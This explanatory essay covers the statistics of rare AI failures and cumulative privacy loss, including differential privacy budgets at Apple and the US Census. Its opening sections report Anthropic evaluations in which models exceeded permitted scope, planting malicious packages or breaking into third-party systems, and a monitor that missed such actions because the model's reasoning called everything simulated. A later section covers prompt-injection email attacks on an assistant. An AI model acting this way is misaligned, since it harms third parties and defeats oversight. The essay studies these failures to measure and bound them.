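Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%. Anthropic advises caution about these figures because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and because the models were right when they concluded that the setting was simulated. Even so, the low failure rate per transcript seems to be due more to how rarely such situations arose than to the models' restraint.

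The numerator also depends on which incidents are included and how severe they must be to count. Anthropic's count leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four categories of milder behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe, and they had minimal real-world impact, but a count of all unauthorised actions would include at least some of them.

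Small counts are uncertain even when the definitions are clear. If incidents occur independently, a count of three is consistent with an expected number between 0.6 and 8.8 (a 95% confidence interval), or 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 runs. The real uncertainty is larger because these incidents were not independent. The same outside partner had built all the exercises involved, so its configuration errors affected many runs at once.

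Independence also matters within a single run, which can contain more than a thousand actions. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each block of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have a 94% probability of backing off within 500 actions. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never back off. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

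### Incidents a search can miss

If a search detects a share s of the real incidents and finds k of them, the real number is about k/s. If s is 50%, four detected incidents suggest eight real ones, and the estimated rate per transcript doubles to about 17 in a billion.

A search can miss an incident by never examining the transcript, as happened in July, or by examining it and failing to recognise what happened. The second search examined far more transcripts, but it counted an incident only if both stages detected it. If the first stage flags 90% of incidents and the second recognises 90% of those, the search detects 81%. If an incident left no sign of internet access in its transcript, that transcript would have been among the 472 million that Claude never reviewed.

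Anthropic does not report a miss rate for the second search, only that it found the four known incidents again. This is only weak evidence that the search misses few incidents. A search that detects each incident with probability s finds all four with probability s⁴, which is 5% when s is 47%. A search that misses about half of all incidents could therefore have passed this check. The check was also easy because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it set up the search.

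Finding nothing new limits how many incidents the search could have missed. If s is 50%, the search would have a 6% chance of missing all of four further incidents and a 3% chance of missing all of five, so the result is compatible with up to four more at the usual 95% standard. If s is 90%, it is compatible with at most one more.

These calculations assume that every incident is equally easy to detect, but Anthropic's tests of a different system, which monitors the company's internal use of its models, suggest that this is not so. That monitor would likely have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Such misses are concentrated in cases where the model's reasoning settles on a harmless explanation, and a second search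 by a similar system may miss the same cases.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that before July, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven runs.

### No failures in n trials

Most safety tests of rare failures find none. A clean result still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose that each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

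(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

When a test of n transcripts finds no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper bound of 3/n on the true failure rate. If the rate were higher, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. The rate may be far below 3/n, and may well be zero.

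With no failures in 100,000 trials, the bound is 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. At that rate, a popular model that receives a billion requests would fail 30,000 times, and the clean test cannot rule this out. In general, n clean trials allow up to 3N/n expected failures over a deployment of N requests. A developer would need three billion clean trials to lower that figure to one failure in a billion requests, and 300 billion to limit the chance of any failure over those requests to 1%.

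The rule also shows why spot checks could not establish how many incidents Anthropic's first-stage scan had missed. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts from the 472 million unflagged ones and found no incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate would be one in 1,000, so there could still be as many as 472,000 incidents. Testing the scan on incidents planted in the transcripts would reveal more for the same effort, provided the planted incidents resembled real ones.

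The bound holds only if the trials resemble the deployment, the trials are independent, and testers recognise every failure. Missed failures are easy to correct for. If testers recognise only a share s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so missing half of them doubles it to 60,000 failures in a billion requests. Dependence between trials is harder to correct for. If 100,000 trials consist of 1,000 prompts run 100 times each, and the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, the sample contains only 1,000 independent cases and the bound is 0.3%.

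### Six thousand failed emails

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited anyone to extract secrets from his AI assistant by sending it email. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of something in an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

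By the rule of three, the success rate per attempt is at most 3/6,000, or 0.05%. This bound applies to an attempt drawn at random from that crowd, against that assistant with those instructions. But one person's attempts are not independent, since they share that person's skill and ideas. Counting people instead of attempts gives a bound of 3/2,000, so at most 0.15% of such participants could be expected to succeed with the effort this crowd made, an average of three attempts each. The test therefore provides little evidence about someone who makes hundreds.

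The test also had only one target. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks on the earlier Opus 4.5 succeeded at an average rate that would have produced 30 successes in 6,000 attempts, but nobody succeeded in most of the main-round scenarios. The test's clean result could therefore reflect a better model, good instructions, a hard target or a less skilled crowd.

Failed attempts by this crowd, however many, can't bound the chance that a specialist would succeed with methods nobody in the crowd tried. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers have made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

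### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that no trial failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a test without failures by measuring how likely each query was to produce one. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. For one fixed piece of text, they can also calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.

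The method starts with m test queries drawn from the same distribution as the queries expected in deployment. Testers measure the elicitation probability p of each and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads out the very small probabilities and rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of test queries that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the second, and so on. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share S:

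log S = aψ + b, with a negative.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the upper tail approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which log S is approximately linear in the score. To forecast the highest score among n deployment queries, they extend the line to S = 1/n. Converting back to probabilities gives a power law,

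−log p(n) = C × n^(−c),

where the constants C and c, both positive, follow from a and b.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries lowers −log₁₀ p by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase also lowers it by a third, it falls to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have missed the behaviour.

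Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer. The aggregate risk follows from the product formula in the first section and can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce a failure.

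In the main experiments, a model generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with measurements on much larger sets. The alternative method fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows average errors as factors, converted from the powers of ten in the paper.

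| Forecast | Error, top-ten method | Error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query's probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

A factor of 50 is a large error, though many of the probabilities were so small that the absolute error stayed below 0.02. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, which matters because underestimates give developers false confidence.

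These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful text. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error for the worst query fell to a factor of about 1.5. But the forecast of whether some query would succeed more than half the time was still wrong in one case out of four.

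The method also worked without attackers. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer writes for an application) and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error was 14 points on questions where no test prompt had yet made the undesired answer the more likely one, which is where a forecast is most useful.

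The forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion deployment queries would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but checking would require running the billion queries. The line depends on only ten points, so it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set, which may also be too small to show the true shape of the tail.

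Later research has reduced the number of samples needed to measure rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a distribution where harmful ones are more common and then corrects for the difference. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities near one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would usually contain no harmful answer. It also forecasts the worst case among unseen queries, but it fitted on 30% of 7,725 queries and forecast the other 70%, so it extrapolated to little more than twice as many queries as it had fitted on.

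Importance sampling needs a suitable second distribution. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many answers in parallel and use the model's internal activity to periodically shift effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that scores for methods that forecast rare failures should penalize underestimates and overestimates differently, since an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate wastes auditing effort. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the agent instead of the forecasting method. During training, it randomly splits each set of tasks into a small part for making a forecast and a large part that stands in for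 deployment, and trains the agent so that its worst case in the large part is predictable from the small one.

### When an adversary changes the traffic

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Let D(x) be the share of ordinary traffic made up of query x, and p(x) its elicitation probability. The failure rate per query is then

r = Σ D(x) p(x),

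summed over all possible queries. A query with p(x) = 90% that makes up one in a trillion of ordinary requests adds less than one in a trillion to r. No test on ordinary traffic is likely to include it, but an attacker who finds it can keep repeating it, as with the filter in the first section.

A weaker forecast still holds if the mix of queries changes by a limited amount. If no query becomes more than w times as common, the failure rate can rise from r to at most w × r. For example, if a new group of users makes some queries up to ten times as common, a bound of 3 in 100,000 becomes 3 in 10,000. An attacker who sends only the one-in-a-trillion query makes w equal to a trillion, and the bound no longer limits the failure rate.

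The same reasoning applies to the eight incidents per billion transcripts. That rate was low because impossible exercises with open internet access were rare, and someone who could create such situations deliberately would see incidents at the much higher rate found within them. The overall rate also does not apply directly to Anthropic's public products, because the models in the incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that the company adds to its released models.

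Jones and colleagues tested only non-adaptive attackers, whose queries all came from a fixed generator. The method can predict whether such an attacker, after failing in 100 attempts, would succeed if given 100,000. It does not predict this for an attacker who studies the failures and changes the queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, and leave the effect of changing queries to future work.

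One alternative is to search directly for the worst query by optimising prompts until the model fails. Jones and colleagues object that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss real ones by searching the wrong prompts. The first objection holds for ordinary users but is weaker for an adversary, who can run the same search and use the prompts it finds.

Jones and colleagues also suggest that developers repeat the forecast during deployment, using recent traffic, to make it less vulnerable to changes in the queries. This should work well for gradual changes, but earlier traffic won't include a query that an attacker prepares elsewhere and sends for the first time.

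## Apple's daily privacy budget and the mathematics of adding up privacy loss

Each attempt or run counted so far either ended in a failure or did not, but privacy is usually lost gradually. Each statistic published from a database may reveal almost nothing about anyone in it, yet enough of them together can reveal nearly every record. Differential privacy measures the small loss at each step so that data holders can add up the losses. Apple uses it to limit what each report from a Mac or iPhone can reveal about the device's owner, but renews the allowed privacy loss every day.

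### How noisy answers reveal a database

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that adding a little noise to each answer does not protect a database that answers many questions. Suppose the database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. An analyst can ask how many people in any group have the disease, and each answer is off by at most E.

An analyst who has asked about every possible group can search for a candidate database whose counts are all within E of the answers. At least one exists, because the true database fits. Some people may have the disease in the candidate but not in reality. The true count for this group is zero, so the answer was at most E and the candidate's count is at most 2E. Since the candidate counts everyone in the group, the group has at most 2E members. The same argument limits the opposite mistake to 2E people,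 so any candidate that fits is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the analyst learns the correct bit for at least 960 of them.

Asking about every group takes 2^n questions, which is impossible for 1,000 people. But Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack for errors much smaller than √n. The attacker asks about random groups, then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find a candidate that fits. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than n. For a million people √n is 1,000, so an error of ten or twenty in each count would offer little protection.

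An analyst who can repeat a question and get fresh noise each time can average out even large random errors, because the average of k answers has an error √k times smaller than that of a single answer. The data holder therefore has to limit the number of answers or add more noise as the number grows. Differential privacy gives a way to calculate how much noise a given number of answers requires.

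### A limit on one person's influence

The standard definition, as Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give it, compares two databases that differ in one person's entry. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such databases x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ = 0, changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1.105, so a 10% probability can rise to at most about 11.05%. A small positive δ allows rare outputs that break this limit.

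A data holder can meet the definition for a count by adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people, which matters when counting people in a village but has little effect on a count for a whole country.

The limit holds for every pair of neighbouring databases and every output, so it does not depend on who is in the database or on what the analyst already knows. The analyst also can't weaken it by doing further calculations on the answer. However, it does not hide facts about whole groups. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, readers learn something about every smoker, including those who were not in the study.

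### Adding up the losses

The privacy loss of an output a is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two databases:

L(a) = ln( P[M(x) = a] / P[M(x′) = a] ).

When δ = 0, this loss always lies between −ε and ε. By the chain rule, the probability of a series of k answers is a product of k conditional probabilities, so the ratio of its probabilities under the two databases is a product of k ratios. Each ratio is at most e^ε, so the product is at most e^(kε). The k steps together are therefore kε-differentially private. This result is called basic composition. If each step also has a δ, the δs add up too, much as in the union bound.

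The result also holds when the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, because the limit on each ratio applies after every possible history. Differential privacy is therefore a history-conditional guarantee, like those in the first section.

Basic composition assumes that every answer gives away as much as it possibly can, always in the same direction. The advanced composition theorem, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published in 2010, takes into account that this almost never happens. It accepts an additional failure probability δ′ of the data holder's choice and bounds the total loss by

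ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 queries with ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 5.26 and the second 1.05, for a total of about 6.3. Basic composition gives 10. The advanced bound also holds when the analyst chooses each query adaptively.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, shows why the losses partly cancel. A person with a secret yes-or-no answer tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, and lies otherwise. Each true answer adds 0.1 to the privacy loss, and each lie subtracts 0.1 because it is evidence for the wrong answer. The average loss per answer is therefore 0.005. After 100 answers, the expected total is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The total reaches 10 only if all 100 answers are true, which has a probability of about one in 10²⁸.

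The formula's first term allows for random variation around the average privacy loss and grows with √k. The second allows for the average itself, which grows in proportion to k but is small when ε is small. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) gives a sharper version, with (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) in place of e^ε − 1. The second term is then exactly the average loss in randomised response, and the total for 100 queries falls to 5.8.

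| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | Advanced composition | Sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 | 103 |

For fewer than 35 queries, basic composition gives a lower total than the 2010 formula, and a data holder can use whichever is lower. The advantage of advanced composition also shrinks as ε grows. At ε = 2, a person using randomised response tells the truth 88% of the time, so most losses have the same sign and few cancel.

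### When the analyst decides when to stop

Advanced composition lets the analyst choose the questions, but the analyst must fix the number of questions and the ε of each before asking the first one. In practice, an analyst who finds a promising pattern may want to use more of the budget on a precise answer, and one who has found what they were looking for will stop early.

Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking noisy questions until an answer exceeds some threshold. This procedure has no fixed ε in advance, because it might run forever. They prove that if it stops after k rounds, the data holder can still use basic composition and add up the values of ε actually used. The usual advanced composition formula for k rounds, however, does not apply.

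They define two tools for this setting. A privacy filter starts with a total budget (ε_g, δ_g) and checks before each query whether to allow it. With probability at least 1 − δ_g, it halts the analysis before the loss exceeds ε_g. A privacy odometer reports a running upper bound on the loss so far, without a preset budget. With probability at least 1 − δ_g, the bound is correct at every point, so the analyst can stop at any time and rely on the latest bound.

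An odometer cannot be quite as precise as a filter. In the proof, an adversary repeatedly applies randomised response with the same ε to one secret, tracks the actual loss, and stops as soon as the loss is unusually high for the number of rounds so far. Advanced composition limits the chance of a high loss to δ_g only for a number of rounds fixed in advance, whereas this adversary decides when to stop based on the loss so far.

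To show how much this helps, Rogers and colleagues look at the running total only at widely spaced checkpoints, each many times later than the last. What happened before one checkpoint hardly affects the total at the next, so each checkpoint adds a nearly independent chance, about δ_g, of a high loss. About log n checkpoints fit into n rounds, so the overall chance is about δ_g × log n. Bringing it back down to δ_g requires replacing ln(1/δ_g) under the square root in the odometer's bound with something like ln(log(n)/δ_g). Here n is also the number of people in the database.

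The difference is small in practice. For a database of n = 1 million people, ignoring constants, it adds 37% to the square-root term at δ_g = 5% but only 9% at δ_g = 10⁻⁶. Data holders normally choose a δ_g far below 1/n, and Rogers and colleagues show that the difference then disappears as n grows.

Constants were the greater obstacle. The first filters had the right rate of growth but were too loose to be useful. Whitehouse and colleagues later built filters that match the sharper version of advanced composition exactly. They noticed that what matters is the sum of the squares of the ε values used so far, not the number of queries. Their filter for δ = 0 at each step allows a query as long as

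√(2 ln(1/δ_g) × Σε²) + ½Σε² ≤ ε_g,

with the new query included in both sums. The next table applies each rule to a total budget of 6.31, with δ_g = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1 for each query.

| Rule | Can the analyst change ε along the way? | Queries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | Yes | 63 |
| Advanced composition | No | 100 |
| Advanced composition, sharper version | No | 118 |
| Filter by Rogers and colleagues | Yes | 54 |
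| Filter by Whitehouse and colleagues | Yes | 118 |

In this example, the original filter allows fewer queries than simple addition, while the newer one gives the analyst full freedom at no cost.

Whitehouse and colleagues also improved odometers. One of theirs, when tuned to be tightest at about 100 queries, bounds the privacy loss at about 6.2 after 100 queries, compared with 5.8 for a schedule fixed in advance. They also explain that no odometer is best at every number of queries, because a bound that is tight early on has to be looser later, and vice versa.

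Fixed schedules had been a particular problem in machine learning, where developers want to adjust or stop training as they see results. *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Lécuyer, 2021) uses a related measure of privacy loss for which a filter only has to add up the losses. Simple rules for adjusting the noise and the amount of data per training step improved the accuracy of an image classifier by more than 2.5% within the same total privacy loss.

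Some researchers go further and let the privacy bound itself depend on the result, for example by reducing the noise until a model is accurate enough. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2026) shows that under one earlier definition for such bounds, an adversary can weaken the guarantee just by processing the published output, which ordinary differential privacy rules out. The paper proposes a definition without this flaw.

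An adversary may also switch between several analyses running on the same data at once, using answers from one to choose questions for another. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (Haney, Shoemate and colleagues, 2023) proves that filters and odometers built for one-off queries remain valid in this case, under several common measures of privacy loss. Running the analyses in parallel gives the adversary no extra advantage, provided the data holder counts the privacy loss from all of them toward the same total.

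### What the Mac's settings allowed

Apple collects statistics such as which emoji people use and which new words they type. It uses the local form of differential privacy, in which each device adds noise before sending a record, so Apple never receives the true record. The guarantee applies to any two values the record could have had, such as two different emoji.

Apple announced the system in 2016 but did not publish its values of ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked them out from the software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. They decompiled the code, traced it as it ran, read the database of stored records, and changed configuration files to see what each setting did. They produced records by typing emoji and misspelled words in the Notes app.

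Each noisy record had an ε of 1 or 2, in line with values common in research. A separate setting controlled how many records of each type the device could send. Every 18 hours, a program randomly selected records for a report to Apple and, for each one, subtracted one from the balance for its data type. Another program topped up the balance every day.

| Data type | ε per record | Records per day | Loss per day |
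|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep links (links into apps) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Deep links were not yet active on the Mac, so the actual maximum privacy loss on macOS 10.12.3 was 6 a day. On iOS 10.1.1, which allowed only one new word a day, the maximum was 14.

Unused allowances rolled over, so the daily figure did not limit the privacy loss on a particular day. Tang and colleagues describe a user who types no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The device would send ten emoji records on that day and ten on the next, for a loss of 10 each day from a data type with a daily allowance of 1. A device's total loss by any date was at most 16 times the number of days since its owner had opted in.

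Apple had protected the limit on single records well. If someone changed a configuration file to set an ε above 2, the software replaced it with 1 and effectively kept the record out of the reports. But the system did not limit the total privacy loss over the life of a device. Apple could also raise the daily allowance in an update without telling anyone. It doubled the number of new words allowed between two versions of macOS, and a test version of iOS 11 raised the permitted daily loss by at least 29.

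### What a monthly loss of 480 means

Over 30 days, a privacy loss of 16 a day adds up to 480 under basic composition. Advanced composition hardly lowers the total when each record reveals this much. With δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the sharper version of its formula still gives about 387, because two-thirds of that 387 is average loss, which does not cancel out.

If an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that some statement about a user is true, then by Bayes' rule a total privacy loss of ε can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε.

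| Total loss | What produces it | Largest factor on the odds | Highest level a 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One emoji record | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | One new-word record | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 6 | One day on macOS 10.12.3 | 403 | 80% |
| 16 | One day at the permitted maximum | 8.9 million | 99.999% |
| 480 | 30 days at the permitted maximum | about 10²⁰⁸ | practically 100% |

A bound of 480 therefore provides no practical privacy guarantee. But it applies to the worst case, in which the user sends the maximum number of records every day and all of them concern the same secret. It does not show that Apple can learn everything about a user.

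Even after years of reports, the privacy loss for any single record, such as one use of a particular emoji, is at most 1, as long as the user's other records would have been the same without it. The large total loss matters for lasting facts that influence many records, such as a person's language, habits or opinions.

If a user's device answers the same yes-or-no question about a lasting preference every day, using randomised response with ε = 1, each answer has a 73% chance of being true, which leaves plenty of doubt. After 31 days, the majority answer has a 99.7% chance of being right.

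Andrea Gadotti, Florimond Houssiau and colleagues later demonstrated a similar weakness in Apple's own method. In their attack, as Imperial College London describes it, an adversary has a set of noisy records from one user. The adversary sorts the possible values into pools, such as emoji by skin tone, and uses the repeated records to infer which pool the user prefers. Brogan's *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed* reports that the researchers could infer a person's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings. Like the averaging in the previous example, the attack works only if the adversary knows which records belong to the same person.

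### Apple's account of its system

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, from December 2017, describes ε as a limit per event, combined with a daily cap on the number of records for each use case. The records carry no device identifiers, and the server immediately discards IP addresses and any association between records. Apple's defence is that it therefore cannot tell whether, for example, an emoji record and a web address record came from the same user.

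If Apple discards identifiers as described, adding up one person's losses overstates what Apple can learn from the stored data. But discarding identifiers protects users only if the server does as Apple promises, whereas noise added on the device protects them even from a dishonest or hacked server. Tang and colleagues left for future work the question of how much unlinking reduces the loss. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, called the measures good protections but pointed out that Apple's paper did not refute the finding that the loss, measured by ε, is unbounded in the long run.

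Apple's *Differential Privacy*, an overview for the public, acknowledges that many observations of a single user could in theory reveal something about that user's activity. Apple limits contributions for this reason, but the limits listed are again daily. Apple allows one record a day for emoji, with an ε of 4, and one for health data types, with an ε of 2. It allows up to two a day for word suggestions, lookup hints and two kinds of Safari data, all with an ε of 4. If the limit of two applies to each of these four separately, the total ε is 38 a day, or 1,140 in a 30-day month, more than twice the total from the 2017 study.

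How private such a system appears depends greatly on the unit its guarantee covers. The blog *Ted is writing things*, which catalogues real deployments, converts Apple's guarantees from single events to everything a user sends in a day. It adds that accounting for Apple's removal of identifiers and mixing of records would presumably improve the guarantees for the combined data. Even the converted figures reset to zero every midnight.

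Apple's privacy budget resets each day, but records from earlier days can still contribute to harm. Apple's overview gives a maximum retention period of 18 months, so records from more than 500 daily budgets can exist at the same time. The same problem can arise in AI agents if their risk records reset between tasks while the effects of earlier actions remain.

Apple still uses differential privacy. In 2025, it described the technique as a long-standing part of its opt-in device analytics and extended it to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. According to Apple's description, quoted by MacStories, the company polls randomly chosen devices on whether they have seen a certain piece of text. The devices answer at random often enough that hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. This protects rare phrases well, but it doesn't limit how often Apple may poll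 the same person. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) reports that, from iOS 27, Apple also asks users to opt in to AI training on their data.

### A fixed total for the census

The US Census Bureau took the opposite approach and set a total before publishing anything. It had adopted differential privacy after its own researchers reconstructed individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census, much as Dinur and Nissim's result predicts. For the 2020 redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts, the Bureau fixed a total ε of 19.61 in June 2021, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing units. It set δ at 10⁻¹⁰. The Bureau then divided the budget among tables and geographic levels, from the whole country down to single blocks.

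A privacy loss of 19.61 is a weak formal guarantee, because it lets the odds on a statement about one person change by a factor of about 330 million. The Bureau also published some figures without noise, including the total population of each state, and later releases from the same census drew on additional budgets. But the loss from the redistricting data stays the same however often people analyse the tables, because further calculation with published results adds no privacy loss. A device that used Apple's full allowance of 16 a day would have passed 19.61 on the second day.

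The comparison is not entirely fair to Apple. The Bureau holds the true records and adds noise only to the published totals, which takes much less noise for the same accuracy. It also publishes a given set of tables once, while Apple wants to follow changing habits for as long as people use its devices.

If a device had to keep its total ε within 19.61 over five years, basic composition would allow it about 0.011 a day. Apple would then need more than 9,000 times as many reports to estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question by randomised response as accurately as at ε = 1. Advanced composition, with the census value of δ, would allow about 0.057 a day and reduce the factor to about 330. With hundreds of millions of users, Apple could probably still rank the most popular emoji under such a limit, but it would have much more trouble finding new words that only a small share of users type.

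## A learning algorithm facing an opponent that remembers its moves

A data holder can cap privacy loss only by limiting what it releases. A learning algorithm can also keep its total loss down by learning which actions lead to small losses and choosing them more often. Online learning theory bounds the learner's losses over a whole run, so its guarantees are cumulative. But these guarantees always compare the learner with some alternative, and the usual alternative is the wrong one to use when the adversary is adaptive.

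### The game

In each of N rounds, a learner picks one of k actions and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. It sees only this loss, not the losses the other actions would have caused. Researchers call this bandit feedback. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an investor who buys advice from one financial expert each day and never learns what the others recommended. An investor who could read all the advice would have full information.

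The opponent decides the losses. Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t if the learner has played x₁ to x_t, so that these functions include all of the opponent's reactions. If X_t is the action the learner really takes in round t, its standard regret is

max over y of E[ Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, X_t) − f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y) ],

where the sum runs over all N rounds, y is a single fixed action, and E is the average over the learner's random choices.

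EXP3, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, is an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, N. It picks actions at random and shifts probability towards those with low losses so far. With k actions, its standard regret is at most √(7Nk ln k). For two actions, this bound is 312 after 10,000 rounds and 3,115 after 1,000,000, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.031 to 0.003. The bound holds even against adaptive adversaries.

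### What standard regret leaves out

The formula evaluates the alternative y after the learner's actual moves X₁ to X_{t−1}. Arora and colleagues point out that this is odd, because it gives the loss of a learner who secretly plays y while the opponent keeps reacting to the actual moves. This makes no difference if the adversary is oblivious, since earlier moves do not affect the losses. But if the adversary is adaptive, no learner could have achieved the loss used in the comparison.

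A learner can lower its regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose the opponent responds to one particular action by setting the loss of every action to 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps playing this action loses 1 in every round after that, but its standard regret stops growing because every other action also has a loss of 1 in those rounds.

Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret as

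E[ Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) ] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

This definition instead compares the learner's run with one in which it plays y from the first round and the opponent reacts to that. The two definitions give the same number against an oblivious adversary.

### An opponent that never forgives

No learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than N against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this using the fact that every learner has some action y that it plays first with probability p > 0. The adversary sets all losses to 0 in the first round. In every later round, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and 0 otherwise.

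The learner's expected loss is p(N − 1). It would have lost nothing by playing any action other than y in every round, so its policy regret is at least p(N − 1). Its standard regret is zero because, after any given first move, all actions incur the same loss. The opponent can choose the learner's most likely first move as y, which makes p at least 1/k. With two actions and a million rounds, the learner's expected loss can be at least about 500,000 with zero standard regret.

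Learning cannot help here because the learner discovers its mistake too late to undo it. An opponent who knows the algorithm can also exploit it more gradually. EXP3's probabilities depend only on what it has observed, so the opponent can calculate them and set each action's loss equal to its current probability. The probabilities then even out, and EXP3 keeps losing about 1/k per round, where k is the number of actions. If the learner instead always played one action, the probability the opponent calculates for that action would fall, and so would the action's loss.

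### Repeating each action in blocks

Suppose the opponent remembers only the last m moves, so the loss in each round depends on the current action and the m before it. A bad move then stops affecting the loss after m more rounds. Arora and colleagues use this to turn any algorithm with low standard regret into one with low policy regret. The new learner divides the run into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each block, it gets an action from the original algorithm and plays it for all τ rounds. It then gives the original algorithm the block's average loss as the loss for a single round.

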